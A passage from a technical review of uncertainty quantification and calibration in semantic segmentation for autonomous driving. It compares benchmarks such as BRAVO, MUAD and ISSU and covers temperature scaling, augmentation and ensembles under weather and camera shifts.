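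In these results, a mixture of experts gave better probabilities than a small ensemble on unfamiliar roads, but it was not better calibrated on corrupted images. Artificial blur and noise also differ from rain on a lens or a street at night, so the comparison would need repeating on images taken in those conditions.

### Large pretrained encoders

Later work starts from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on very large image collections for use in many tasks. In *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026) built on SAM2, a model for outlining objects. They kept its encoder, added a decoder that assigns the classes, and trained the whole network on Cityscapes. The larger version reached a mean intersection-over-union of 82.4%, close to the best specialised networks in their comparison.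 They ran out-of-domain tests with artificial fog and rain at the strongest settings.

They compared four ways of estimating uncertainty:

- Monte Carlo dropout, with ten runs per image;
- a "sub-ensemble" of ten decoders that share one encoder;
- predictions on flipped and rescaled copies of the image;
- an evidential head that outputs a Dirichlet distribution.

In the reported comparison, the methods trade off accuracy, reliability and running time, and none is best at all three. The design also limits what the comparison can show about epistemic uncertainty in fog, because all ten decoders in the sub-ensemble receive the same features. If the encoder maps a foggy road and a clear sidewalk to the same features, the decoders cannot distinguish them.

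Segmentation became drastically worse when a single evidential head produced both the classes and the evidence, so Landgraf and colleagues gave each task a separate head. They measured every method's uncertainty by predictive entropy, which ignores the total evidence behind the class probabilities. The comparison can therefore show whether an evidential network's predictions are useful in fog, but not whether its evidence decreases there.

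They also set the threshold to each image's median uncertainty, as in the semi-supervised study. As a result, calibration error is their only uncertainty measure that responds when uncertainty rises or falls uniformly across an image.

Pretraining also makes it harder to claim that fog is unfamiliar to a model. A foundation model's encoder has processed a wide range of photographs, which may well include foggy streets. Good results in fog could mean that the uncertainty method extrapolates well, or that the encoder had already learned what fog looks like. The same ambiguity applies to UniMatchV2 and its supervised baseline, which both used the pretrained encoder DINOv2. The distinction matters for the claim that a method works without examples of the shift, though it may not matter to a developer. Training the same decoder on an encoder pretrained without adverse weather would help separate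 the two explanations.

### A change of camera

These experiments provide much less evidence about cameras than about weather and light. The simulated sunsets and artificial fog keep the camera fixed. The ambiguous roads come from the same data set as the training images. Some of the corruptions in Cityscapes-C imitate a different camera, but the results combine them with artificial weather.

The Indian street scenes come closest, since they change the place and the camera together. In the four networks above, calibration error rose from 0.7–1.9 points on Cityscapes to 4.1–6.5 points on IDD. That is far below the roughly 20 points on ACDC, so a new camera in a new country doesn't necessarily harm calibration as much as bad weather does. But the camera alone could have a larger effect than the IDD results show, because it might make a network overconfident while something else about the scenes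 made it underconfident, and the two effects would partly cancel.

In the farmland study described earlier, segmentation became much worse when the sensor changed. The study did not measure uncertainty, so we don't know whether the network was confidently wrong or appropriately unsure.

Researchers could run a cleaner experiment by mounting two cameras side by side and recording the same streets at the same moment. They could train a network on images from one camera, freeze it, and test it on both. If average confidence exceeded accuracy by a larger margin on the new camera, the change of camera would have made the network more overconfident. The AUROC for wrong pixels, calculated separately for each camera, would show whether the uncertainty score could still be used to detect errors. The same design would work for a change of lens, resolution or image-processing software, but not directly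 for a laser scanner, which produces distances instead of colours and usually needs a different network.

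## Does finding unknown objects go with knowing when predictions are wrong?

Anomaly benchmarks test whether uncertainty is high on unknown objects, while most of the experiments above tested whether it is high on pixels the model mislabelled. Researchers have to measure both on the same models to learn whether models that do well on one test also do well on the other.

### The BRAVO Challenge

*The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition designed to test error detection and unknown-object detection together. Entrants submitted a map of predicted classes and a map of confidence for each image, so the same confidence values had to identify both errors and unknown objects. The organisers evaluated each subset of images as a whole, so confidence also had to be comparable between images. In the main track, entrants could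 train only on Cityscapes.

| Subset | Content | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Real fog, night, rain and snow | Known classes |
| SMIYC | Real SegmentMeIfYouCan scenes with unusual objects | Unknown objects |
| Synrain | 500 Cityscapes images with artificial raindrops on the lens | Known classes |
| Synflare | 308 Cityscapes images with artificial light flares | Known classes |
| Out-of-context | 329 Cityscapes images with random backgrounds | Known classes |
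| Synobjs | 656 Cityscapes images with inserted objects from 26 classes | Both |

The organisers combined the results into two indices. The semantic index is the harmonic mean of six measures on pixels of known classes: mean intersection-over-union (IoU), one minus the expected calibration error (ECE), and four measures of how well confidence ranks correct predictions above wrong ones. The out-of-distribution index is the harmonic mean of three measures of how well low confidence identifies pixels of unknown objects.

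Across the submissions, the correlation between the two indices was −0.05. Some submissions did well on only one. PhyFea, which trains a network to respect physical constraints on where classes can appear, scored 66.3 on the semantic index but 22.5 on unknown objects. The standard version of PixOOD, an anomaly detector, scored 40.4 on the semantic index and 79.1 on unknown objects.

Noisy measurements are unlikely to explain the near-zero correlation, because scores for the four weather conditions in ACDC correlated strongly with one another, at 0.72 to 0.97. Scores for ACDC fog also correlated at 0.88 with scores for artificial raindrops. But the SMIYC scores, which cover only unknown objects, correlated at −0.03 with fog, −0.04 with rain, 0.03 with snow and 0.37 with night.

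These correlations describe a varied collection of entries, many of them variants from the same team. The two abilities could still improve together within one family of models. *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman, 2024) reports that replacing a small DINOv2 encoder with a large one raised the semantic index slightly, from 69.1 to 70.8, and the index for unknown objects from 70.6 to 84.8.

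### Two decoders on the same backbone

Kerssies and colleagues won the main track by attaching a single linear layer to DINOv2 and fine-tuning the whole network on Cityscapes. They also tried a Mask2Former decoder on ViT-g, the largest version of DINOv2. This allows a closer comparison than the competition as a whole does. All figures in the table are percentages or scores out of 100.

| Measure | Linear layer | Mask2Former |
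|---|---|---|
| Semantic index | 70.0 | 49.7 |
| Mean IoU | 77.6 | 78.2 |
| ECE | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| AUROC, correct against wrong pixels | 92.3 | 87.9 |
| Wrong pixels accepted when 95% of correct ones are | 37.6 | 63.6 |
| Index for unknown objects | 83.4 | 92.1 |
| AUROC, unknown objects against known classes | 96.9 | 98.8 |
| Known pixels flagged when 95% of unknown ones are | 15.3 | 4.5 |

With Mask2Former, the network segmented known classes slightly better than the linear layer did and was much better at finding unknown objects, but its confidence predicted its errors less well. On ACDC, where only known classes count, it scored 49.1, compared with 67.7 for the linear layer.

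One partial explanation is how the decoders compute confidence. The linear layer's softmax probabilities must sum to one even on a strange object, but Mask2Former computes its class scores from masks, and these need not sum to one. If no mask covers a pixel, the pixel's scores can be low for every class. Kerssies and colleagues suggest that predicting separate masks helps the decoder determine which pixels belong to a known class, but they leave the cause of the difference to future work.

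Confidence on errors may be worse because Mask2Former classifies whole regions. If it gives a large region the wrong class with high probability, every pixel well inside that mask gets high confidence. Nobody has tested this explanation on these networks, but it would fit the finding by de Jorge and colleagues, mentioned earlier, that Mask2Former ranked its errors poorly on ACDC.

Shrinking the encoder's image patches from 16 to 8 pixels across in the large version of DINOv2 also raised the index for unknown objects, from 84.8 to 88.1, but lowered the semantic index from 70.8 to 69.8.

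In an extreme case, one of the organisers' baselines scored higher on the index for unknown objects (59.2) than the two other baselines in the track, but its AUROC for separating correct from wrong pixels was 47.0, slightly below chance. This baseline used a Mask2Former network with a Swin-B encoder. Vu and colleagues list it in one table as RbA, a score that treats regions rejected by all masks as anomalous.

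### Are the semantic scores really about calibration?

The semantic index mostly measures ranking and accuracy. The harmonic mean of the averaged measures is about 70 for the linear layer and 52 for Mask2Former, close to the official 70.0 and 49.7. If Mask2Former's ECE fell from 5.0 to 1.8 and nothing else changed, its harmonic mean would rise only from 52.0 to 52.2. The gap between the decoders therefore comes almost entirely from how they rank errors.

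One of the ranking measures, the area under the precision-recall curve for errors, also depends on how common errors are. A network trained from ordinary ImageNet weights scored 54.7, against 39.3 for the linear layer on ViT-g, although its AUROC was lower (89.2 against 92.3). Its mean IoU was only 44.9, so it made far more errors. This dependence cannot explain the difference between the two decoders, whose mean IoU was almost the same, but it makes comparisons across the whole competition harder to interpret.

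Some entrants also submitted confidence values that were not probabilities of being correct. PixOOD's score measures how unusual a pixel is relative to the training data. Its developers stretched scores between 0 and 0.05 to span 0 to 0.8, to avoid losing detail when saving them as images. This leaves the ranking of pixels unchanged, but ECE is calculated as if a stretched value of 0.8 meant an 80% chance that the label is right.

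An ensemble that Smith and Ferrie entered was among the best at ranking errors, with an AUROC of 92.5, but had an ECE of 52.7. Overconfidence alone could produce an ECE that high only if more than half of the ensemble's pixels were wrong, which is implausible with a mean IoU of 73.9, so its confidence must have been far too low.

The ensemble averaged two Mask2Former networks with a network of another design. Mask2Former's class scores already lie between 0 and 1. If the ensemble's code passed them through softmax, a pixel with a score of 1 for one class and 0 for the other 18 would get a confidence of only

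$$\frac{e}{e + 18} = 0.13$$

Averaging two such values with a confidence near 1 from the third network gives 0.42. If 95% of the pixels are correct, the gap is 0.53, almost exactly the reported value. The same calculation for a version with only one Mask2Former network gives a gap of 0.38, and its reported ECE was 38.6 points. With an ECE of 2 points, the larger ensemble's semantic score would have been about 74 instead of 65. Differences in scale like this could hide some of the relationship between the two indices, though they don't affect the AUROCs.

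### Low calibration error under perturbation

The linear-layer networks that Kerssies and colleagues submitted had ECEs between 1.7 and 2.5 points without any explicit calibration technique. This seems to contradict the gap of about 20 points that de Jorge and colleagues found on ACDC. Part of the difference arises because the lower ECEs are averages over five subsets, four of which contain altered Cityscapes images and so show familiar streets.

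Averaging cannot fully explain this. If the five subsets count equally, an average error of 1.8 points means the error on ACDC is at most $5 \times 1.8 = 9$ points, even if the other four subsets had none. A model can therefore have low calibration error under perturbation without training on labelled images of bad weather.

It is unclear why the ECE values are low, and Kerssies and colleagues say they need further investigation. Large-scale pretraining cannot be the whole explanation, because the network with ordinary ImageNet weights also had an ECE of 1.7, even though its segmentation was much poorer. Reporting calibration separately for fog, rain, snow and night would be a useful next step.

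More varied training data did not clearly help either. In BRAVO's other track, entrants could train on seven data sets, including images of Indian streets and synthetic ones, but the best entry scored lower overall than the best entry trained only on Cityscapes. UNCV's *BRAVO Challenge* (2025) continues both tracks and adds one for training on synthetic images.

### Unknown objects in bad weather

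BRAVO mostly tests unknown objects and adverse weather in separate images, but a vehicle may encounter both at once. *MUAD* (Franchi, Yu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a synthetic data set for such cases. It has 3,420 training images with no unknown objects or adverse weather. The test images include scenes with unknown objects alone and scenes that combine them with weak or strong adverse weather.

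Franchi and colleagues evaluated LDU, their method based on learned prototypes, with DeepLabv3+ on four of the test sets. The AUROC in this table measures how well each method separates unknown objects from known classes. ECE is a fraction, so 0.308 means 30.8 percentage points.

| Method | Normal: ECE | Objects: ECE | Objects: AUROC | Weak weather: ECE | Weak weather: AUROC | Strong weather: ECE | Strong weather: AUROC |
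|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.014 | 0.061 | 0.862 | 0.308 | 0.635 | 0.436 | 0.602 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.017 | 0.065 | 0.844 | 0.133 | 0.751 | 0.381 | 0.686 |
| Ensemble | 0.013 | 0.059 | 0.871 | 0.245 | 0.654 | 0.423 | 0.610 |
| LDU | 0.014 | 0.059 | 0.882 | 0.267 | 0.778 | 0.423 | 0.711 |
| MIR | 0.014 | 0.060 | 0.622 | 0.334 | 0.514 | 0.424 | 0.447 |

For softmax confidence, calibration error was about 5 points higher with unknown objects alone than on normal images. Adding weak adverse weather raised the error by another 25 points and made detection of unknown objects much worse. How much this global shift harmed calibration and detection varied by method.

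In weak adverse weather, LDU was the best at finding unknown objects, but its calibration error was twice that of dropout. In strong adverse weather, its AUROC was much higher than that of softmax confidence, but its calibration error was only about one point lower. A developer who chose LDU to find unknown objects would still get very misleading confidence in such weather.

MIR's calibration figures and mean IoU match those of a softmax baseline with constrained layers to the last digit. The calibration figures therefore presumably describe the network's ordinary confidence rather than MIR's density score, which the AUROC describes. The constraint also lowered mean IoU on normal images from 68.9% to 54.0%.

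On other data, LDU's advantage was in calibration instead. At the second level of corruption on Cityscapes-C, its ECE was 0.131, against 0.229 for softmax confidence. On BDD Anomaly, a set of real street scenes with two unknown classes, its AUROC was only slightly better, 87.1% against 86.0%. The experiments used different networks, but they give no reason to expect equal improvements in finding unknown objects and in knowing when predictions are wrong.

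### The 2023 MUAD challenge

Results from a competition on MUAD suggest a closer relationship. *The Robust Semantic Segmentation UNCV2023 Challenge Results* (Yu, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) lists 19 entries, ranked by their AUROC for finding unknown objects. Three have no calibration figure because their confidence values were not normalised, and one duplicates the baseline. Across the remaining 15, the correlation between AUROC and calibration error is about −0.70, so entries that were better at finding unknown objects tended to be better calibrated.

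| Entry | AUROC, unknown objects | ECE | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st place | 0.952 | not available | 0.489 |
| 2nd place | 0.952 | 0.073 | 0.512 |
| 5th place | 0.851 | 0.060 | 0.645 |
| Baseline | 0.734 | 0.288 | 0.369 |
| Last place | 0.709 | 0.097 | 0.531 |

The last entry is the clearest exception, since it was worse than the baseline at finding unknown objects but much better calibrated.

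This correlation probably reflects how good the models are overall. The baseline was an older network with standard training, while many entrants used ensembles, newer architectures or more augmentation, which could improve both measures. The top two teams also added artificial rain and snow to their training images, so their results do not show how a model handles rain and snow it was not trained on. If the organisers counted the pixels of unknown objects as errors when calculating ECE, low confidence on those objects would also directly improve both measures.

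The winning team found that, as training continued, mean IoU rose while AUROC for unknown objects fell. It attributed this to the networks fitting the known classes without adapting to unknown ones, so it produced the class map and the confidence map separately.

The team chose each pixel's class by a vote among three networks after long training on MUAD. To estimate confidence, it fine-tuned the networks differently to keep them sensitive to unknown objects. It started with SegFormer's confidence map and replaced values wherever the combined Mask2Former confidence was below 0.6. It then divided the image into regions, and if more than half of a region's pixels had a confidence below 0.4, it gave every pixel in that region the region's lowest value.

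This procedure is sensible for finding objects, but a pixel's confidence may no longer match the reliability of its predicted class. A road pixel can receive low confidence because its neighbours looked strange, even when the vote on its class was reliable. The winning score therefore gives little information about whether the system's confidence could be used to identify its errors.

### A new city or a new camera

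ISSU (2025), a set of real images from Indian roads, separates changes of place from changes of camera more clearly. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, by Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, describes its labels, which cover the 19 Cityscapes classes and anomalies such as animals, tyres and piles of stones. Models can train on ISSU's 3,436 training images or on Cityscapes. One test set has 980 images from the same source as ISSU's training images. The other has 1,140 labelled frames from a consumer dashcam, often of lower quality.

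The table shows results for two detectors that use no outlier data. RbA works with masks, and PixOOD makes a statistical decision for each pixel using pretrained features. The false-alarm rates are again measured at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalous pixels.

| Training and test images | RbA: average precision | RbA: false alarms | RbA: mean IoU | PixOOD: average precision | PixOOD: false alarms | PixOOD: mean IoU |
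|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, same source | 75.7 | 73.4 | 73.1 | 20.3 | 39.4 | 65.8 |
| India, then dashcam | 36.5 | 94.9 | 57.8 | 6.2 | 56.5 | 55.1 |
| Cityscapes, then India | 43.3 | 97.3 | 57.2 | 11.4 | 73.7 | 56.3 |
| Cityscapes, then dashcam | 15.7 | 98.5 | 41.3 | 4.8 | 80.7 | 48.7 |

Changing the camera within India harmed detection about as much as changing the training city did. Average precision slightly exaggerates the camera's effect, because the measure is lower when anomalies are rarer, and they cover 1.2% of the dashcam pixels but 2.2% of the others. The dashcam set also consists of video clips from different drives, so the camera isn't the only difference.

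EAM, which assigns anomaly scores to masks before combining them, shows the most sudden change. Without outlier data, its false-alarm rate was 5.9% on images from the training source and 92.9% on the dashcam images. When Laskar and colleagues split the training-source images by lighting, the rate was 5.1% by day and 95.6% in poor conditions, which include night, rain, fog and dawn. Average precision fell only from 77.7 to 73.9.

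The two measures disagree because the false-alarm rate depends on the anomalies that are hardest to find. Suppose a detector gives 90 of 100 anomalous pixels very high scores but scores the other 10 below almost every road pixel. Catching 95 anomalous pixels then requires a threshold so low that nearly the whole image counts as anomalous. The false-alarm rate can therefore reach 93% because the detector missed some anomalies completely, even if uncertainty did not rise on ordinary pixels.

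This seems to be part of what happened with EAM. When Laskar and colleagues set the threshold to flag 5% of known pixels, EAM still detected 81.8% of anomalous pixels in the dashcam images, compared with 94.4% in images from the training source.

False-alarm rates also depend on which part of the image is tested. After training on Cityscapes, PixOOD had a false-alarm rate of 5.1% on the Indian images and 10.8% on the dashcam images when only the road was tested, compared with 73.7% and 80.7% for the whole scene. Roads look much the same in different cities and vary less than the shops, fences and crowds beside them. Testing only the road did not help RbA in the same way, and its rates there were 99.1% and 99.3%.

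Laskar and colleagues did not measure ECE or how well uncertainty ranks errors among known classes. The fall in mean IoU shows that the models made more mistakes, but not whether their scores rose on the mislabelled pixels. The dataset labels both known classes and anomalies, so researchers could measure this without collecting new images. The dataset would be a weaker test of unfamiliar lighting, because the Indian training images already include rain and low light.

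### When is a false alarm really false?

Anomaly detectors often flag familiar kinds of object in unfamiliar scenes. Zhang, Sakmann and colleagues (2023) encountered this in *Anomaly-Aware Semantic Segmentation via Style-Aligned OoD Augmentation* after improving the outlier data used in training. Objects cut from COCO photographs differ in visual style from Cityscapes images, so a network may learn to detect the style instead of the object. Zhang and colleagues restyled the objects to match Cityscapes before pasting them into street scenes, then fine-tuned only the network's classification layer.

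On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, which resembles Cityscapes, style alignment raised average precision from 52.3 to 69.9 with one version of DeepLabv3+. A larger version with the same type of score wrongly flagged 5.9% of normal pixels when set to detect 95% of unknown-object pixels. On Road Anomaly, the larger version wrongly flagged 38.1%, and its average precision was 46.4, compared with 70.9 on Fishyscapes.

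Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that domain shift is the cause. Their examples include high scores on unfamiliar fences and on roads made of small stones. Subtracting the smallest logit from the largest reduced false alarms slightly on the familiar streets of Fishyscapes, from 6.4% to 5.5%, but increased them on Road Anomaly, from 39.0% to 43.4%. Prior2Former, which uses no outlier data, also gave higher scores throughout some unusual scenes.

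Whether these alarms are mistakes depends on what the score is used for. An anomaly benchmark counts a high score on a fence as a false alarm, because a fence is not an unknown object. But if the network labelled the fence as a wall, the same score would correctly warn of an error. Researchers could use ACDC's labels to check what share of the flagged pixels the network mislabelled. Road Anomaly's labels don't allow this check, as explained earlier.

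### Training the score to separate the two shifts

Gao and colleagues found that some anomaly detectors react to changes in appearance as well as to anomalies. One of these is RPL, which is trained with COCO images as outliers. Gao and colleagues' method trains the detector's score to rise only for anomalies. Its image generator starts from a Cityscapes label map with the outline of a new object pasted in, and a text prompt sets the place, time and weather.

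The pixels then fall into three groups: known classes in the original image, known classes in the generated image, and unknown objects. Their average uncertainties are $u_i$, $u_c$ and $u_o$ in this simplified version of the training loss, whose last term appeared earlier:

$$\max(0, \lambda_1 - (u_o - u_i)) + \max(0, \lambda_2 - (u_o - u_c)) + \max(0, \lambda_3 + u_c - u_i)$$

Suppose $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are 0.4 and $\lambda_3$ is 0. A detector that reacts to both kinds of shift might have uncertainties of 0.2 on the original street, 0.5 on the generated street and 0.7 on the unknown object. The three loss terms are then 0, 0.2 and 0.3. If uncertainty on the generated street drops to 0.2, the loss becomes zero. These direct comparisons train the detector to raise its score for a deer but not for snow on a road.

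Gao and colleagues train the model in two stages. In the first, they freeze the segmentation network and train only a new layer that computes uncertainty. In the second, they also adjust the network's features and train it to label the generated images. They ignore the pixels with the largest segmentation losses, because parts of a generated image sometimes do not match the label map.

The table gives results with DeepLabv3+ on ACDC scenes with generated objects and on MUAD.

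| Method | ACDC: average precision | ACDC: false alarms | ACDC: mean IoU | MUAD: average precision | MUAD: false alarms | MUAD: mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.9 | 55.5 | 46.9 | 1.3 | 72.8 | 29.5 |
| RPL | 77.8 | 1.2 | 46.4 | 27.7 | 24.5 | 29.9 |
| Gao and colleagues | 82.4 | 1.0 | 54.1 | 36.1 | 18.7 | 31.3 |

The new method was better than RPL on every measure. However, RPL flagged only 1.2% of known pixels on the ACDC scenes, so its reaction to real bad weather cannot have interfered much with finding objects there. Either RPL's uncertainty in bad weather was well below its uncertainty on the objects, or the generated objects were unusually easy to find. The interference was more serious on MUAD.

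When Gao and colleagues trained Mask2Anomaly on their generated images of new conditions without changing its training method, average precision on Road Anomaly rose from 79.7 to 85.5, but false alarms also rose, from 13.5% to 22.4%. When they used their own training method with the same images, false alarms fell to 7.5%. The comparison between weather and objects in their loss may therefore matter as much as the images.

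This method depends on synthetic outliers, so its results do not show that a model can learn the distinction from ordinary training images. It also does not train the score to flag mislabelled pixels of known classes. Gao and colleagues did not report calibration or how well the score ranks such errors.

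## What reduces the miscalibration without outlier data?

Without outlier data, developers can still correct a network's confidence after training, train it on altered copies of its own images, or average the predictions of several networks. These methods use only labelled images from the training domain. Others also use unlabelled images of the new conditions, which take much less work to obtain than labelled ones, but the shift is then no longer unseen.

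These methods also differ in how much computation they need at run time and in whether they change the overall level of uncertainty, the ranking of pixels by uncertainty, or both.

### One temperature for all images

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_c(T) = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted labels do not change. Developers usually choose the $T$ that minimises cross-entropy on labelled images kept out of training.

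A temperature fitted on clear images corrects the model's overconfidence on those images, which may be much smaller than its overconfidence in fog. The table gives an invented two-class example, where the gap is the difference between the two classes' logits.

| Pixels | Gap | Accuracy | Confidence, uncorrected | With $T = 1.36$ | With $T = 3.64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 4 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
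| Fog, same gap | 4 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Fog, smaller gap | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

A temperature of 1.36 calibrates the clear pixels but leaves foggy pixels that have the same gap overconfident by 20 points. Raising the temperature to 3.64 calibrates those foggy pixels but makes the clear ones underconfident by 20 points. No single temperature calibrates both, because pixels with equal gaps get equal confidence at any given temperature. One temperature would be enough if fog shrank the gap by the right amount, as in the last row, but nothing in training ensures that it does.

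De Jorge and colleagues fitted one temperature per network on Cityscapes images. Calibration improved overall for every network, and most for the SegFormer models, which had been the worst calibrated on Cityscapes. Calibration error remained much larger on Indian and adverse-weather images than on Cityscapes. The newer networks were still not clearly better calibrated than the older ones.

Temperature scaling mainly changes the level of uncertainty. It can also change how pixels rank by confidence, but only with more than two classes, because confidence then also depends on how many classes rival the top one. For example, logits of (2, 0, 0) give a confidence of 0.79 and logits of (1.2, 0, −10) give 0.77, but at a temperature of 2 the order reverses, with confidences of 0.58 and 0.64. De Jorge and colleagues found no significant change in how well confidence ranked errors. Temperature scaling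 adds one division per logit at run time.

These corrections do not transfer directly to Mask2Former, because it adds up class scores over masks instead of applying a softmax to one set of logits per pixel. De Jorge and colleagues therefore tested it only without correction. Prior2Former builds its scores in a similar way, so it would need a different kind of correction.

### A temperature for each group of images

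If foggy images need a higher temperature than clear ones, the temperature could depend on the image. One method groups the calibration images by the network's features and fits a temperature to each group. A new image gets the temperature of the nearest group. De Jorge and colleagues adapted this method from image classification and used 16 groups.

With groups made from Cityscapes images alone, calibration on the shifted images improved only slightly. Each night scene was still assigned to a daytime group, whose temperature had been fitted to daytime errors. Varying the colour, brightness and contrast of the calibration images did not reliably help. When the calibration set also contained labelled Indian and adverse-weather images, night scenes were grouped with other night scenes and calibration error dropped substantially. That version works well for a vehicle that must handle several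 known conditions, but it no longer tests an unseen shift.

Even with calibration images from the test domain, 16 temperatures were not clearly better than one, and sometimes they were worse. De Jorge and colleagues prove that reducing the calibration error in every group can increase the error on all the images together. Suppose two equally large groups have the same confidence, but one group's accuracy is 10 points above its confidence and the other's is 10 points below. The errors cancel, so the pooled calibration error is 0. If new temperatures leave both groups with accuracy 5 points below confidence, each group's error halves, but the pooled error rises to 5 points. The higher pooled error is misleading here because both groups are better calibrated than before.

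This method applies one temperature to all the pixels in an image, so it changes the uncertainty of images relative to each other more than the ranking of pixels within an image. Shifted images tended to fall into groups with higher temperatures, which made low average confidence a better sign of an unfamiliar image, even though calibration hardly improved. At run time, the method only has to compare the image's features with the 16 group centres.

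### A temperature for each pixel

Local temperature scaling trains a small network to predict a temperature for each pixel from the image and the logits. In the comparison by de Jorge and colleagues, it was clearly the best of the three methods on shifted images, especially in adverse weather, although it was trained only on Cityscapes. For some segmentation networks, it gave better calibration on ACDC than a single temperature fitted on ACDC. On ordinary Cityscapes images, a single temperature worked best.

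A correction learned in clear weather helps surprisingly much in fog or at night. This may be because clear images also contain dim, blurred or low-contrast regions where the segmentation network is too confident. The calibration network could learn to raise the temperature in any region that looks like this. An ablation fits this explanation, although results varied between architectures. Under the strong shift, a calibration network that received only the image generally did better than one that received only the logits, while on familiar images the logits were more useful.

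Training the calibration network on images from all three data sets further lowered the error on shifted images but raised it on Cityscapes. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that the badly calibrated images dominated the training loss.

Local temperature scaling changes both the level of uncertainty and the ranking of pixels by uncertainty, because two pixels with the same logits can get different temperatures. It sharply improved how well confidence ranked errors on ACDC, but made no significant difference to the ranking on the other data sets. It also improved the detection of shifted images. At run time, it adds one pass through a small network, which takes much less computation than running an ensemble.

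### How well do these corrections survive corruption?

Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026) tested a larger set of corrections on Cityscapes in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*. They trained five networks that differed only in their random seeds, fitted each correction on 50 clean images, and applied it unchanged to test images, each corrupted with noise, blur, extra brightness, JPEG compression or artificial haze.

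The five networks were combined by averaging either their probabilities or their logits, and the choice affects confidence. If one network gives road a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.40, averaging the probabilities gives 0.70, but averaging the logits gives 0.89. A very confident network has more influence on averaged logits than on averaged probabilities.

The table gives expected calibration error in percentage points.

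| Prediction | Mild corruption | Strong corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 7.0 | 15.3 |
| Ensemble, averaged probabilities | 4.6 | 8.7 |
| Ensemble, averaged logits | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| Averaged probabilities, one temperature | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Averaged logits, one temperature | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| Averaged logits, local temperatures from logits | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| Averaged logits, local temperatures from log-probabilities | 3.7 | 6.3 |

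Kirscher and colleagues conclude that ensembling alone does not reliably correct miscalibration under a shift. Ensembling did reduce calibration error here, but 8.7 points remained under strong corruption, even with averaged probabilities. Applying a single temperature fitted on clean images reduced this to 6.2 points, so such a correction can help on corrupted images but may not be enough.

They also report an error of only 1.1 points on clean images for averaged probabilities with one temperature. The rise from 1.1 to 3.9 under mild corruption looks too steep, since the uncorrected ensemble's error rose only from 4.4 to 4.6. The clean and corrupted figures may come from different ways of averaging, so it is safer to compare results within each column of the table.

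Local temperatures had a much smaller advantage here than in the tests by de Jorge and colleagues. With logits as input, they were no better than a single temperature. A likely reason is that Kirscher and colleagues' calibration network apparently did not receive the image, since its reported parameter count is only large enough for the class scores. In the earlier ablation, the image was the more useful input under strong shifts. The shifts also differ, since haze drawn over a Cityscapes image only roughly imitates the fog, snow and darkness in ACDC.

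The last two rows of the table differ in whether the calibration network receives raw logits or log probabilities. Logits of (4, 1, 0) and (14, 11, 10) give identical probabilities, but a network that receives raw logits could assign them different temperatures. Taking the logarithm of the probabilities gives (−0.07, −3.07, −4.07) in both cases, which removes the arbitrary offset. This change adds no parameters, and it lowered the error under strong corruption from 7.2 to 6.3 points.

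More flexible corrections can damage the segmentation. Matrix scaling computes new logits as $Wz + b$, where $W$ is a full matrix that mixes the classes. With 20 classes, it has 420 parameters, all fitted on the 50 clean images. Under strong corruption, it changed the predicted label of 8.1% of pixels and lowered the Dice score from 70.2 to 64.4. Its calibration error was 11.0 points, compared with 7.1 for temperature scaling with a single temperature, which changed no labels. Kirscher and colleagues prove that matrix scaling reduces to temperature scaling if it is never allowed to change the predicted class.

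### Altered training images and more varied ensembles

Augmentation gives much larger gains in some experiments, because it also reduces the number of errors. In *Closer Look at the Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation under Distributional Shift*, Cygert, Wróblewski and colleagues (2021) trained DeepLabv3+ on images from the computer game GTA and tested it on Cityscapes. They also trained it on Cityscapes and tested it on BDD, a set of driving images that includes some taken in rain, in snow and at night. Their simplest augmentation randomly changes the brightness, contrast and hue of the training images.

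Accuracy in the table is the percentage of pixels labelled correctly, and calibration error is in percentage points. The ensemble of three uses networks with different backbones, all trained with colour changes. The ensemble of five adds two networks trained on images redrawn in the style of paintings.

| Method | GTA to Cityscapes: accuracy | Calibration error | Cityscapes to BDD: accuracy | Calibration error |
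|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 60.1 | 23.4 | 83.9 | 9.6 |
| Colour changes | 83.7 | 6.5 | 89.4 | 5.1 |
| Ensemble of three | 84.7 | 2.5 | 91.3 | 2.0 |
| Ensemble of five | 86.3 | 1.1 | 91.7 | 1.1 |

On the shift from GTA to Cityscapes, the painting styles alone did about as well as the colour changes, with 83.9% accuracy and a calibration error of 5.1 points.

Colour changes apparently improved calibration by raising the network's accuracy rather than by lowering its confidence. If a network is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. For the GTA network, that sum is 83.5% with standard training and 90.2% with colour changes, so average confidence seems to have risen by about 7 points while accuracy rose by almost 24. The network may still assign high confidence to its remaining errors.

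Augmentation adds no computation at run time. It can change both the level and the ranking of the uncertainty estimates, since it produces a different trained network. Training on altered colours also weakens the claim that the network has not seen changes in lighting, and it can make unknown objects harder to detect.

Averaging lowers confidence more directly. For any set of $M$ networks,

$$\max_c \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_c^{(m)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \max_c p_c^{(m)}$$

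so the ensemble's confidence at a pixel never exceeds the average confidence of its members. The two are equal only if all members can agree on a most probable class. If one member gives road 0.9 and another gives sidewalk 0.6, their average confidence is 0.75, but the ensemble's is 0.65. This corrects overconfident members but makes well-calibrated ones too cautious. On ordinary GTA images, the five networks had an average calibration error of 0.2 points, and combining them raised it to 1.0.

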